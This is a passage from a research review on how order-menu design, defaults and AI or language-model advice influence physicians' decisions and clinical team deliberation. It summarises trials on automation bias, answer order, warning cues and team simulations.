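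Labels can also divide a menu and prompt a relevant clinical question. In one study that Raban and colleagues reviewed, a quick list originally offered a urine analysis or a urine culture. The hospital replaced these with one option for patients with symptoms of infection and another for patients without them. Urine cultures fell by about three per 100 orders. Doctors had to consider the patient's symptoms to use the new menu, which regrouping the tests alone would not have required.

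### Defaults

Changes to default orders have had larger and more consistent effects. Raban and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of 24 changes to hospital record systems, none of which used alerts that interrupt the doctor. Nine of the changes altered a default, and the studies reported an improvement for all nine. The table shows five of them.

| Order | Change to the default | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
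| Platelet count after a platelet transfusion | Preselected | 7.0% | 59.4% |
| Red-cell measurement after a red-cell transfusion | Preselected | 8.3% | 57.5% |
| Antiseptic mouthwash on admission | Added as an automatic order | 55.3% | 90.4% |
| Breathing test before and after asthma treatment | Preselected | 18.8% | 55.9% |
| Continuous heart monitoring | Preselection removed | 79.1% | 21.3% |

The platelet study is unusually good evidence that the default caused the change, because orders fell back to 7.5% of patients when the researchers reversed the default. Many of the other studies only compared periods before and after a change, so something else at the hospital could have contributed to their results. Raban and colleagues rated only one of the 18 studies as having a low risk of bias, and that study did not test a default.

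A default can also make doctors' choices more alike without changing the average. One study introduced a default of 10 or 20 opioid tablets for patients leaving hospital, who previously had no default quantity on their prescriptions. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, but the mean number of tablets did not change significantly. Presumably some doctors who would have prescribed fewer also accepted the default.

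Removing an option from the list can have just as large an effect, even if doctors can still find it elsewhere. One hospital removed a starch-based fluid from its admission order set, and the share of patients receiving it fell from 54.1% to 3.1%. Another replaced combination opioids with non-opioid drugs in its order set for care after caesarean births, and opioid use fell by 75%. Adding an option has had less predictable results. When an intensive care unit added an alternative stomach-protecting drug to its order set, the share of patients prescribed it rose from zero to 20%, but adding regular paracetamol made no difference. A review of 39 studies, summarised by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, also found that the most effective changes often altered a default or limited the choices.

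Doctors may keep a default because it saves effort and because they assume that whoever set it had a good reason. Interviews at Michigan Medicine, a US university hospital, support both explanations. Researchers there had lowered the default number of opioid doses after tonsil removal from 30 to 12 for patients aged 12 to 25, without announcing it. Compared with a control group, the share of prescriptions for 12 doses rose by 45.3 percentage points and the number of doses fell by 29.2%. Patients' reports of pain control did not change.

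For *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 of the surgeons afterwards. None had noticed the new default, although ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses. Several of those ten wrongly believed that the default had not affected how much they prescribed. If clinicians don't notice that a default has changed, their team may never discuss it.

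Many of the surgeons said a default shows them what is expected. "We're very hardwired to believe Epic," said one resident, referring to the hospital's record system. Another said the default saves working out the number of pills or asking the attending, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. This remark is the closest any of these studies comes to addressing deliberation. Even a brief question gives the attending a chance to explain why a particular patient needs more or fewer pills than usual, and the resident a chance to mention something the attending has missed.

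Not everyone would regret losing that conversation. One resident said that attendings left the decision to residents about half the time anyway, and another welcomed a departmental standard because trainees do not look up all the evidence for every operation. If a group of specialists agreed on the standard, they have still deliberated, but earlier and about patients in general. This does not justify poorly chosen defaults, and one resident had seen some that were far too high and others set at a single dose.

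### Number of options

Doctors who have more good treatments to choose from may be less likely to choose any of them. Redelmeier and Shafir reached this conclusion in an influential 1995 experiment, which Collins (2025) summarises in *More options, more action*. Family doctors read about a patient with osteoarthritis. When they could prescribe one medication, 72% did so, but when they could choose between two, only 53% prescribed either. Redelmeier and Shafir argued that the difficulty of choosing between the two drugs led some doctors to start neither.

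Altinger and colleagues found the opposite 30 years later. They randomly assigned 402 US primary care physicians to see either one alternative to a patient's current plan or several. Each physician judged two cases. One was an updated version of the osteoarthritis case, in which the current plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon and the alternatives added an anti-inflammatory drug to the referral. In the other, a patient with back pain had asked for more opioid medication, and an alert suggested one to four anti-inflammatory drugs instead.

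Physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62.1% when they saw two or more. The increase was larger in the opioid case (from 30.5% to 56.4%) than in the osteoarthritis case (from 57.5% to 67.8%). Offering more than two made no clear difference. In the opioid case, 55.2% chose an alternative when offered two, 58.8% when offered three and 55.2% when offered four.

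Part of the increase could come from physicians who clicked at random, because a longer list gives them more chances to leave the current plan. A random choice would select an alternative 50% of the time with one alternative, 67% with two and 80% with four. This explanation is less likely because the results stayed flat beyond two alternatives and the trial excluded people who answered too fast or failed attention checks. However, each subgroup in that comparison had fewer than 70 physicians, so the trial could have missed a moderate rise. The two main groups also differed more than randomisation would normally produce: 58% of the physicians who saw one alternative were women, compared with 41% of those who saw several.

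The grouping experiment suggests another possible explanation. Adding a second anti-inflammatory drug increases that class from half of the options on the screen to two-thirds, which makes the class more prominent and may make it look like the recommended approach. This would not explain why Redelmeier and Shafir saw a fall. Their experiment had only one primary care case, and the drugs in the newer trial came with exact doses, which may have made them easier to compare. A 2006 study also failed to reproduce the original finding. The newer result is more convincing for alerts that suggest several similar drugs, although neither experiment involved real patients.

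*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more options help a doctor find the best treatment, which neither of the earlier experiments did. The researchers gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 plans that combined fluids with drugs to raise blood pressure. Five specialists had already rated every plan.

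An AI system advised the physicians on all but one of their cases. Depending on the group, it showed a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers deliberately used complex cases, in which the system's advice was often poor.

| Advice | Top-rated plan chosen | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
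| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, so the single recommendation may be no better than a short list or no advice. Even so, the researchers had expected the less directive formats to help physicians think for themselves, and they found no sign of this.

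Physicians who saw one poor recommendation often adjusted it. They might, for example, accept the fluid plan but change the blood pressure drugs. These adjusted plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further from the recommendation. Physicians who saw two or three options chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, up from 15.6% without advice. This increase was not significantly smaller when the options were poor.

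Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation is easier to read and so leaves more attention for the patient. Several physicians, nearly all in the group given options to consider, disliked seeing very different suggestions. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

The effect of adding options probably depends on how the options relate. Altinger and colleagues used similar drugs that were all appropriate, and a second drug added support for leaving the current plan. In the sepsis cases, the options could conflict and some were bad. A team might benefit more than a lone physician from opposing options, because its members could argue for each one. Arguing would take time, though, and the English colorectal team described earlier spent only about three minutes on each patient.

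Lists may also discourage clinicians from thinking of other possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so radiologists stop searching for a sixth. They base this explanation on earlier research into how people judge whether a branching diagram of possible causes is complete, but their own experiment did not test it.

Even one suggestion can lead people to consider fewer diagnoses. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question* (2022) reports an experiment in which medical interns read cases with or without a diagnosis suggested by a general practitioner. They listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with an incorrect one. Their accuracy did not change significantly. The suggestion came from a doctor, so software might have a different effect. A small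 loss of alternatives could matter more in a team, because each member would have fewer possibilities to offer the others.

### A recommender for medical orders

Most of these menus were the same for every patient, but an order recommender builds a list for each patient and updates it as the doctor works. In *OrderRex clinical user testing*, Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) tested one at Stanford University. The system had learned which orders tend to occur together from the records of more than 74,000 hospital patients, much as a shopping website learns which products customers buy together.

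OrderRex shows two lists of up to ten orders. The first ranks orders by how likely doctors are to place them next, given the information the system has about the patient. The second ranks them by how strongly they are associated with similar cases rather than with patients in general, so a rarer but more specific test can appear near the top. A routine blood test might therefore be at the top of the first list but not appear in the second.

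The 43 physicians in the trial each treated five simulated patients with conditions such as meningitis or a blood clot in the lung. They had the recommender for three patients, chosen at random, and could search for orders or open ordinary order sets for all five. They used its suggestions in 98% of the cases where it was available. They also placed more orders when they had it, a median of 16 compared with 15. The estimated increase was 9% (95% confidence interval 1% to 17%).

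A panel of four physicians scored each order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). The average score per order was almost the same with and without the recommender (difference −0.11, confidence interval −0.41 to 0.20), and the cases took about as long. The recommender therefore did not noticeably lower the quality of individual orders, but we can't tell from the trial whether the additional orders would have helped a real patient. The panel members also co-wrote the study, and their scores agreed only moderately before discussion.

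In *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) reported that 34 physicians ordered about a quarter of what the recommender showed them, compared with 17% of the results from manual searches. With the recommender available, 59% of their orders came from its lists.

OrderRex learned from past orders at the same hospital, so its lists largely reflect what doctors there have usually done. A junior doctor could consult them instead of asking a colleague. But the lists do not include the reasons a colleague might give, or show whether the doctors who placed those orders disagreed about them.

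## Trials with individual physicians: wrong advice, timing and warnings

A physician who reads an AI's suggestion before a meeting may arrive with a different opinion than they would have formed alone. Researchers have measured this change, mostly with written cases, in physicians who did not discuss their answers with colleagues. The results therefore concern the opinion one member would bring to a team.

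### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

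Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or contradicted each one, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

Physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of the physicians' top diagnosis was 90.5% with unchanged advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

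These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the error group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the error group scored about 62% on the altered ones. The training did not prevent this loss. It may have reduced the loss, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

An earlier experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,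 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience therefore helped, but even the experts got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that covers 13 studies comparing correct and incorrect advice, also reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow bad advice. In some of the studies, participants agreed with incorrect recommendations less often than correct ones, so they were catching some of the errors.

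### Automation bias, or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that the trial may have measured the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. A physician who reads a misleading note from a colleague would probably make more mistakes too.

The trial's design leaves this possibility open because both groups used ChatGPT-4o and differed only in whether its advice contained planted errors. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to give other physicians the same advice, with and without the errors, but attribute it to a human source such as a senior colleague. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points whether physicians believed the advice came from an AI or a person, wrong information would be enough to explain the drop. Any additional drop when physicians believed the advice came from an AI would be automation bias.

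A group with no advice would also help, because the gap between scores with right and wrong advice combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given. If these physicians would have scored 75% on their own, as American physicians did with a similar scoring system in a trial described below, the gap on the altered cases (85% against 62%) would consist of 10 points of missing help and 13 points of harm.

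In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the physicians could see them in only some, chosen at random. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where it was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden.

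Physicians often made the same mistake as the AI even when its suggestions were hidden, presumably because the same features of the case misled both. Without that comparison, all of the 55.8% might have looked like automation bias. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the trial was small enough to miss a real effect. Physicians who could see the suggestions also included a correct diagnosis among their three answers more often (74.6% compared with 62.3%). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

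Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested how the stated source of advice affects physicians. They gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told the physicians that some of it came from an AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse whether the physicians believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

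This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it predates the wide use of conversational models. Physicians may respond differently to a fluent answer from a system they use every day. Repeating the comparison in a trial with such a model would answer this question better than more trials in which all the advice comes from an AI.

The distinction matters less to a team than to a psychologist, because the physician brings a worse opinion to the discussion either way. If several members have read the same wrong answer, their opinions are also less independent, so the group gains less from combining them.

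### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians notice a faulty system once they see what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

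The classification was false. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, however the AI had classified them. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, so 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

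| Drug and AI classification | Patients given the drug | Mean rating of effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, high sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

The average rating of the effective drug was almost exactly right for low-sensitivity patients, but the physicians mistakenly thought that the drug worked better in the other group. They also withheld a useful treatment from nearly half of the patients whom the AI had wrongly classified as unlikely to benefit.

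With the useless drug, both ratings were far too high. The physicians had enough information to rate it more accurately, because on average they left about 19 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues think that giving a drug often and seeing many recoveries creates an illusion that the drug caused them. In both experiments, physicians who treated more low-sensitivity patients also rated the drug as more effective for them (r = 0.40 and 0.57), but these correlations do not show which led to which.

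After all 60 patients in the first experiment, the physicians still rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. A hospital may therefore learn little about which doctors will follow a faulty system by asking them how much they trust AI.

The physicians may have been biased, or they may have been sensibly deferential. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate these explanations, but argue that the ratings of effectiveness, at least, should have followed the evidence. They recruited participants through an online platform and relied on their word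 that they were doctors.

The objection to Qazi and colleagues' trial also applies here, because no group received the same false classification from a human. In an earlier version of the experiment, members of the public followed the classification in much the same way, although the researchers had not presented it as an AI's. This suggests that a false classification may be enough to mislead people, whatever its source.

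The results also make it harder to tell when a doctor's judgement is independent. A doctor who has used such a system for a year might repeat its error in good faith, telling colleagues that patients like this one rarely respond. Clinical experience was one of the decisive sources of authority in the New Zealand cancer meetings described earlier, so the team might accept the error as the doctor's own experience, even though nobody had consulted the AI about this patient.

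### Following part of the advice

Experienced clinicians treating sepsis were much less likely to follow AI advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatment for four patients, using real hospital data. For both fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, the clinicians chose whether to start or increase treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. They decided on the first patient's treatment without AI and received an AI recommendation for each of the other three.

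Clinicians' choices fully matched the AI's recommendation about 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% of the time when they didn't. The AI may have changed only about one decision in eleven, and the difference in agreement was not statistically significant. The researchers had deliberately picked moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians usually do, so a more conventional system might have matched the clinicians more often without influencing them more.

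Agreement with the usual treatment, defined as the choice most senior doctors favoured, was 63% without AI and 50% with it. Part of this fall is an artefact, because the researchers identified the usual treatment from senior doctors' answers without AI and then included those same answers in the 63%. The AI may also have drawn people away from the usual treatment.

In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, two always accepted at least part of its advice, and three either followed it completely or decided for themselves, depending on how sure they were. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept a recommended drug but also give some fluid, or agree with the treatment but wait to see how the patient responded before starting it. Explaining the recommendation made clinicians rate the AI as more useful but had no clear effect on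 how often they followed it.

Simple counts of agreement miss this behaviour because a clinician who follows half of a recommendation counts as disagreeing. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often don't capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

Their group's next study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasoning itself. In it, 25 doctors in advanced specialist training prepared treatment plans for four complex sepsis patients. They were asked to imagine presenting these plans on morning rounds, when an intensive care team reviews its patients together. Although the rounds never took place, this setup makes the study unusually relevant to what a doctor would say to colleagues.

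The doctors had AI information for three of the four patients. Depending on the screen, it included unusual features of the case, the risk of death or of needing another drug, what other clinicians had done for similar patients, or a recommended plan. Some screens mentioned possible treatments without recommending one.

Mentioning a treatment may be enough to make doctors consider it. For a patient who had accumulated too much fluid, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screens mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, considered giving them, and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. With such small groups, this difference is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test, the author's calculation).

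Doctors sometimes abandoned a plan after learning that few other clinicians had chosen it, which the researchers saw explicitly in four cases. In another case, everyone who learned that most clinicians had withheld blood pressure drugs chose fluids instead. One doctor was reassured to learn that no plan was clearly more common than the others, because there was "probably not one right answer". Showing doctors what others have done could discourage an unusual idea before anyone mentions it on rounds, while showing that practice varies might make such an idea easier to defend.

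Highlighting an unusual feature could also lead doctors away from the decision it would normally support. One screen highlighted a patient's history of heart valve disease, which would normally be a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further evidence, decided that the problem had resolved, and became more willing to give fluids. None of the six doctors without AI gave this patient more than a litre. The study examined how the doctors reasoned and did not score their plans, so it is unknown whether giving fluids more freely was better.

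Doctors rarely adopted a plan that conflicted with their first assessment, and did so only after finding a new explanation for it. Those who rejected a recommendation sometimes worked out a better justification for their own plan. Either way, the doctor would have had a reason to give on rounds, which is more useful to a team than a recommendation alone if the reason is sound and the doctor did not invent it to justify the AI's answer.

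### The AI's opinion before or after the physician's

One possible remedy is to have physicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing them the AI's answer first.

The researchers were trying to explain why an earlier study had found disappointingly little benefit from giving some physicians access to a language model. In that study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

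In the newer trial, Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work as a collaborator. It analysed the case, listed where its answer agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and commented on each diagnosis. The physician could then question it. Seventy US physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's.

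| Answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements improved on the physicians' unaided answers, by 6.8 points when the physician went first (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and by 9.9 points when the AI did (4.7 to 15). The difference between the arrangements was 3.0 points in favour of the AI going first, but the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

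The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect the patient most directly. This would be expected if physicians anchor on the first opinion they see and that opinion is usually better than their own. With a less accurate AI, the same anchoring could make seeing the AI's opinion first worse than answering first. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial did not test whether answering first protects physicians from bad advice.

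After physicians revised their answers, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12 (about 8% of cases). The gains have more than one possible cause. The unaided scores came from the physicians who answered first, so their improvement includes any benefit from looking at the case again. Participants also had more experience with AI than those in the 2024 trial, which used the same cases. In this trial, 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

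When physicians answered first, the AI unexpectedly began to copy them. Participants pasted their answers into the system with the case, and the AI did not always ignore those answers as instructed. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. Everett and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, so the exact figures need confirmation, but they fit the earlier finding that a clinician's hunch can change a model's ranking.

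A designer could avoid this by having the software produce its answer from the case alone and reveal it only after the physician has answered. Neither answer would then be influenced by the other. If the physician answers first but the software receives that answer before producing its own, only the physician's answer is independent.

Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, but the difference was not significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

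These results give a physician working alone little reason to insist on answering before seeing the AI's advice. The trial did not measure what a team could gain by combining opinions its members had formed without the AI, as in the three-clinician example.

### Warnings beside each recommendation

Another approach is to let physicians see the AI's advice immediately but warn them when it may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning as a behavioural nudge, a cue that influences a choice without restricting it. As in the group's 2025 trial, physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six written cases, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of the AI's recommendations. This time 72 physicians took part and the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1.

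Everyone could choose whether to consult the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic idea of how often to expect mistakes. The other showed an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light beside each recommendation. Three language models from different families scored each recommendation, and the system averaged their scores to produce the rating.

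Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to substantial. This gain can't be compared directly with the 14 points lost in the 2025 trial, because the two trials used different models and different physicians, and the newer one had no group with error-free advice. The newer trial's sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, originally registered a plan for 50 participants.

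Physicians received both cues together, so the effect of each is unknown. The case-specific light was probably more useful, since a general accuracy figure does not help a physician decide which of six recommendations to doubt. An average across all six cases also combines how many errors the physicians caught with how often they rejected good advice because of a misleading light, and a hospital would want to know these separately.

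The planted errors may have been too easy for the system to catch. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so three other models had a good chance of detecting the errors. Natural errors can be harder to detect because language models often fail on the same cases. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and might trust it more than if there were no light. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a better test.

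With the nudge, physicians can read the AI's diagnosis before forming their own, so it does not preserve independent judgement the way asking for their answer first does. It may still improve the opinion they take to a meeting.

### Information with or without a recommendation

Software can also summarise the facts and leave the conclusion to the physician. In theory, this preserves more of the physician's own judgement. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this approach in time-pressured decisions about badly injured children.

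Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems took part, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians. Each watched 12 simulated cases of injured children in which a voice reported the injury, vital signs and examination findings, as a team leader at the foot of the bed would hear them. The reports lasted about 90 seconds, and participants then had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed interventions such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

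In three cases, participants had no AI support. In another three, a screen collected the information as the voice reported it and highlighted abnormal values. In the remaining six, the screen did the same and, when the report ended, added the estimated risk and a recommendation on each of the two treatments. The researchers set these recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | p |
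|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone and no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information plus recommendation and no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information plus recommendation and information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that participants made more correct decisions with the first kind of support in the row. Only the combination of information and recommendation was significantly better than no AI. It was not significantly better than information alone, so the trial does not establish that adding the recommendation helped. Neither kind of support made participants slower.

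The timing of the answers adds to this doubt. In a third of the decisions in the recommendation cases (134 of 408), participants moved on before the recommendation appeared. After seeing a correct recommendation, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times and kept the wrong answer 51 times. After seeing an incorrect recommendation, they changed a right answer to a wrong one twice.

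Answers that participants settled on before the end of the report were also more accurate in the recommendation cases (64%) than with information alone (55%) or no AI (56%), even though the recommendation had not yet appeared. Some of this difference may arise because mistakes that participants later corrected are not counted as early answers. It could also be chance, or participants may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation.

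Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions made with correct and incorrect AI recommendations (p = 0.47). About half of all first answers came after the vital signs but before the examination findings, so many participants had already decided when the AI's recommendation appeared. Earlier experiments reviewed in the paper found that people can be less likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong, if it is delayed or if they are asked for an answer first. Late advice may therefore protect physicians from the AI's errors but also prevent it from correcting theirs.

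The timing of a recommendation is harder to choose in an emergency than in a written case. An early recommendation can stop a team from preparing an unnecessary transfusion but relies on incomplete information, while a later one is better informed but may come after the team has acted.

Participants disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had taken them into account, and some valued being made to stop and reconsider. Twelve ignored them, several because they thought the advice lacked nuance. Participants were less concerned about the summaries, although one surgical trainee pointed out that a summary can also mislead by emphasising the wrong fact.

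Some participants feared that if they departed from the AI's recommendation, team members might distrust them or they might face legal action. Another surgical trainee expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, because they assumed it had learned from the best standard of care. Doctors in the experiment could privately choose a different answer, but in a resuscitation room, where everyone can see the recommendation on a screen, they would have to disagree with it aloud.

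## Simulations with whole clinical teams

In a simulation, researchers can watch a team respond to software without putting a patient at risk. Some simulations use a mannequin whose pulse, breathing and blood pressure change during treatment. In others, a hospital's cancer specialists discuss past patients as if they were new ones. Researchers can give several teams the same case and compare their decisions.

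Few simulations with whole clinical teams have included an algorithm. In all but one of the studies below, teams talked while they decided, so the results are more relevant to deliberation than those from physicians working alone. The remaining study paired one physician with a researcher playing a nurse. The studies are small, with between 4 and 45 teams, and only two randomly assigned teams to work with or without an algorithm.

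### Objecting with the help of a machine

For the largest study, *Human-AI teaming* (2023), Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues filmed 180 intensive care physicians and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to 45 teams of four, none of which had worked together before. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with one of three emergencies: a heart attack that had disturbed the heart's rhythm, a collapsed lung after multiple injuries, or septic shock.

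The AI was a ventilator that continuously measured the patient's oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide and lung mechanics and adjusted the breathing support by itself, work that doctors and nurses used to do. It did not diagnose the patient or recommend treatments, so the teams had no suggestion to accept or reject. However, team members could look up detailed information about the patient's breathing on its screen. Everyone had used the ventilator for at least six months.

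A trained coder watched the videos and sorted 9,850 actions into five types: seeking information from a colleague, seeking it from the ventilator, using other equipment, developing a hypothesis about the diagnosis, and speaking up with a doubt or contradiction. A second person coded a tenth of the data, and the two agreed well. Two intensive care physicians scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist of about 30 items. Bienefeld and colleagues then split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams.

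The two groups did each of the five things about equally often. In 20 minutes, members of the higher-performing teams spoke up 5.7 times on average, compared with 4.7 in the other teams, and consulted the ventilator 16.5 times, compared with 19.1. None of these differences was significant, so the groups differed, if at all, in the order in which they did these things.

The researchers used lag sequential analysis, which tests whether one action follows another more often than chance would predict. Suppose a video contains 1,000 pairs of consecutive actions. The first action is consulting the ventilator in 200 pairs, and the second is speaking up in 60. If the two were unrelated, speaking up would directly follow consulting the ventilator about 200 × 60 / 1,000 = 12 times.

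Now suppose the sequence happened 22 times, 10 more than expected. The analysis divides this difference by the typical size of chance variation, √(12 × 0.8 × 0.94) = 3.0, which gives z = 3.3. A z above 1.96 means the sequence is significantly more common than expected, and a z below −1.96 means it is significantly less common. The numbers in this example are invented, and the table gives the actual results.

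| First action | Next action | z, higher-performing teams | z, lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | New hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulting a colleague | New hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Consulting a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Members of the higher-performing teams were especially likely to object just after consulting the ventilator. In one example, a team member rejected a colleague's diagnosis of fluid around the heart, pointing out that the breath volumes on the ventilator were far too low and that they could not hear the right lung clearly.

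Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to speak up because they fear embarrassment or conflict, and that an objection feels less personal when it rests on a machine's data. The theory section raised the opposite possibility that a shared suggestion would make doubts harder to voice. Both could be true, because this ventilator supplied evidence without suggesting an answer. A member could use that evidence to tell colleagues something they had not noticed, much as members of a group with a hidden profile need to do.

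The evidence that higher-performing teams differ from the others is stronger for speaking up than for hypotheses. The paper reports p = 0.012 for the z of 1.55, which would be significant, but a z of 1.55 corresponds to a p of about 0.12, so the printed value is probably a typing error. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. A rough direct comparison of their z-values gives p = 0.30 for hypotheses and p = 0.003 for speaking up (author's calculation).

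Even the second figure may be too optimistic. The analysis pooled the actions of all the teams in each group and treated each action as independent, so a few talkative teams could account for much of the result.

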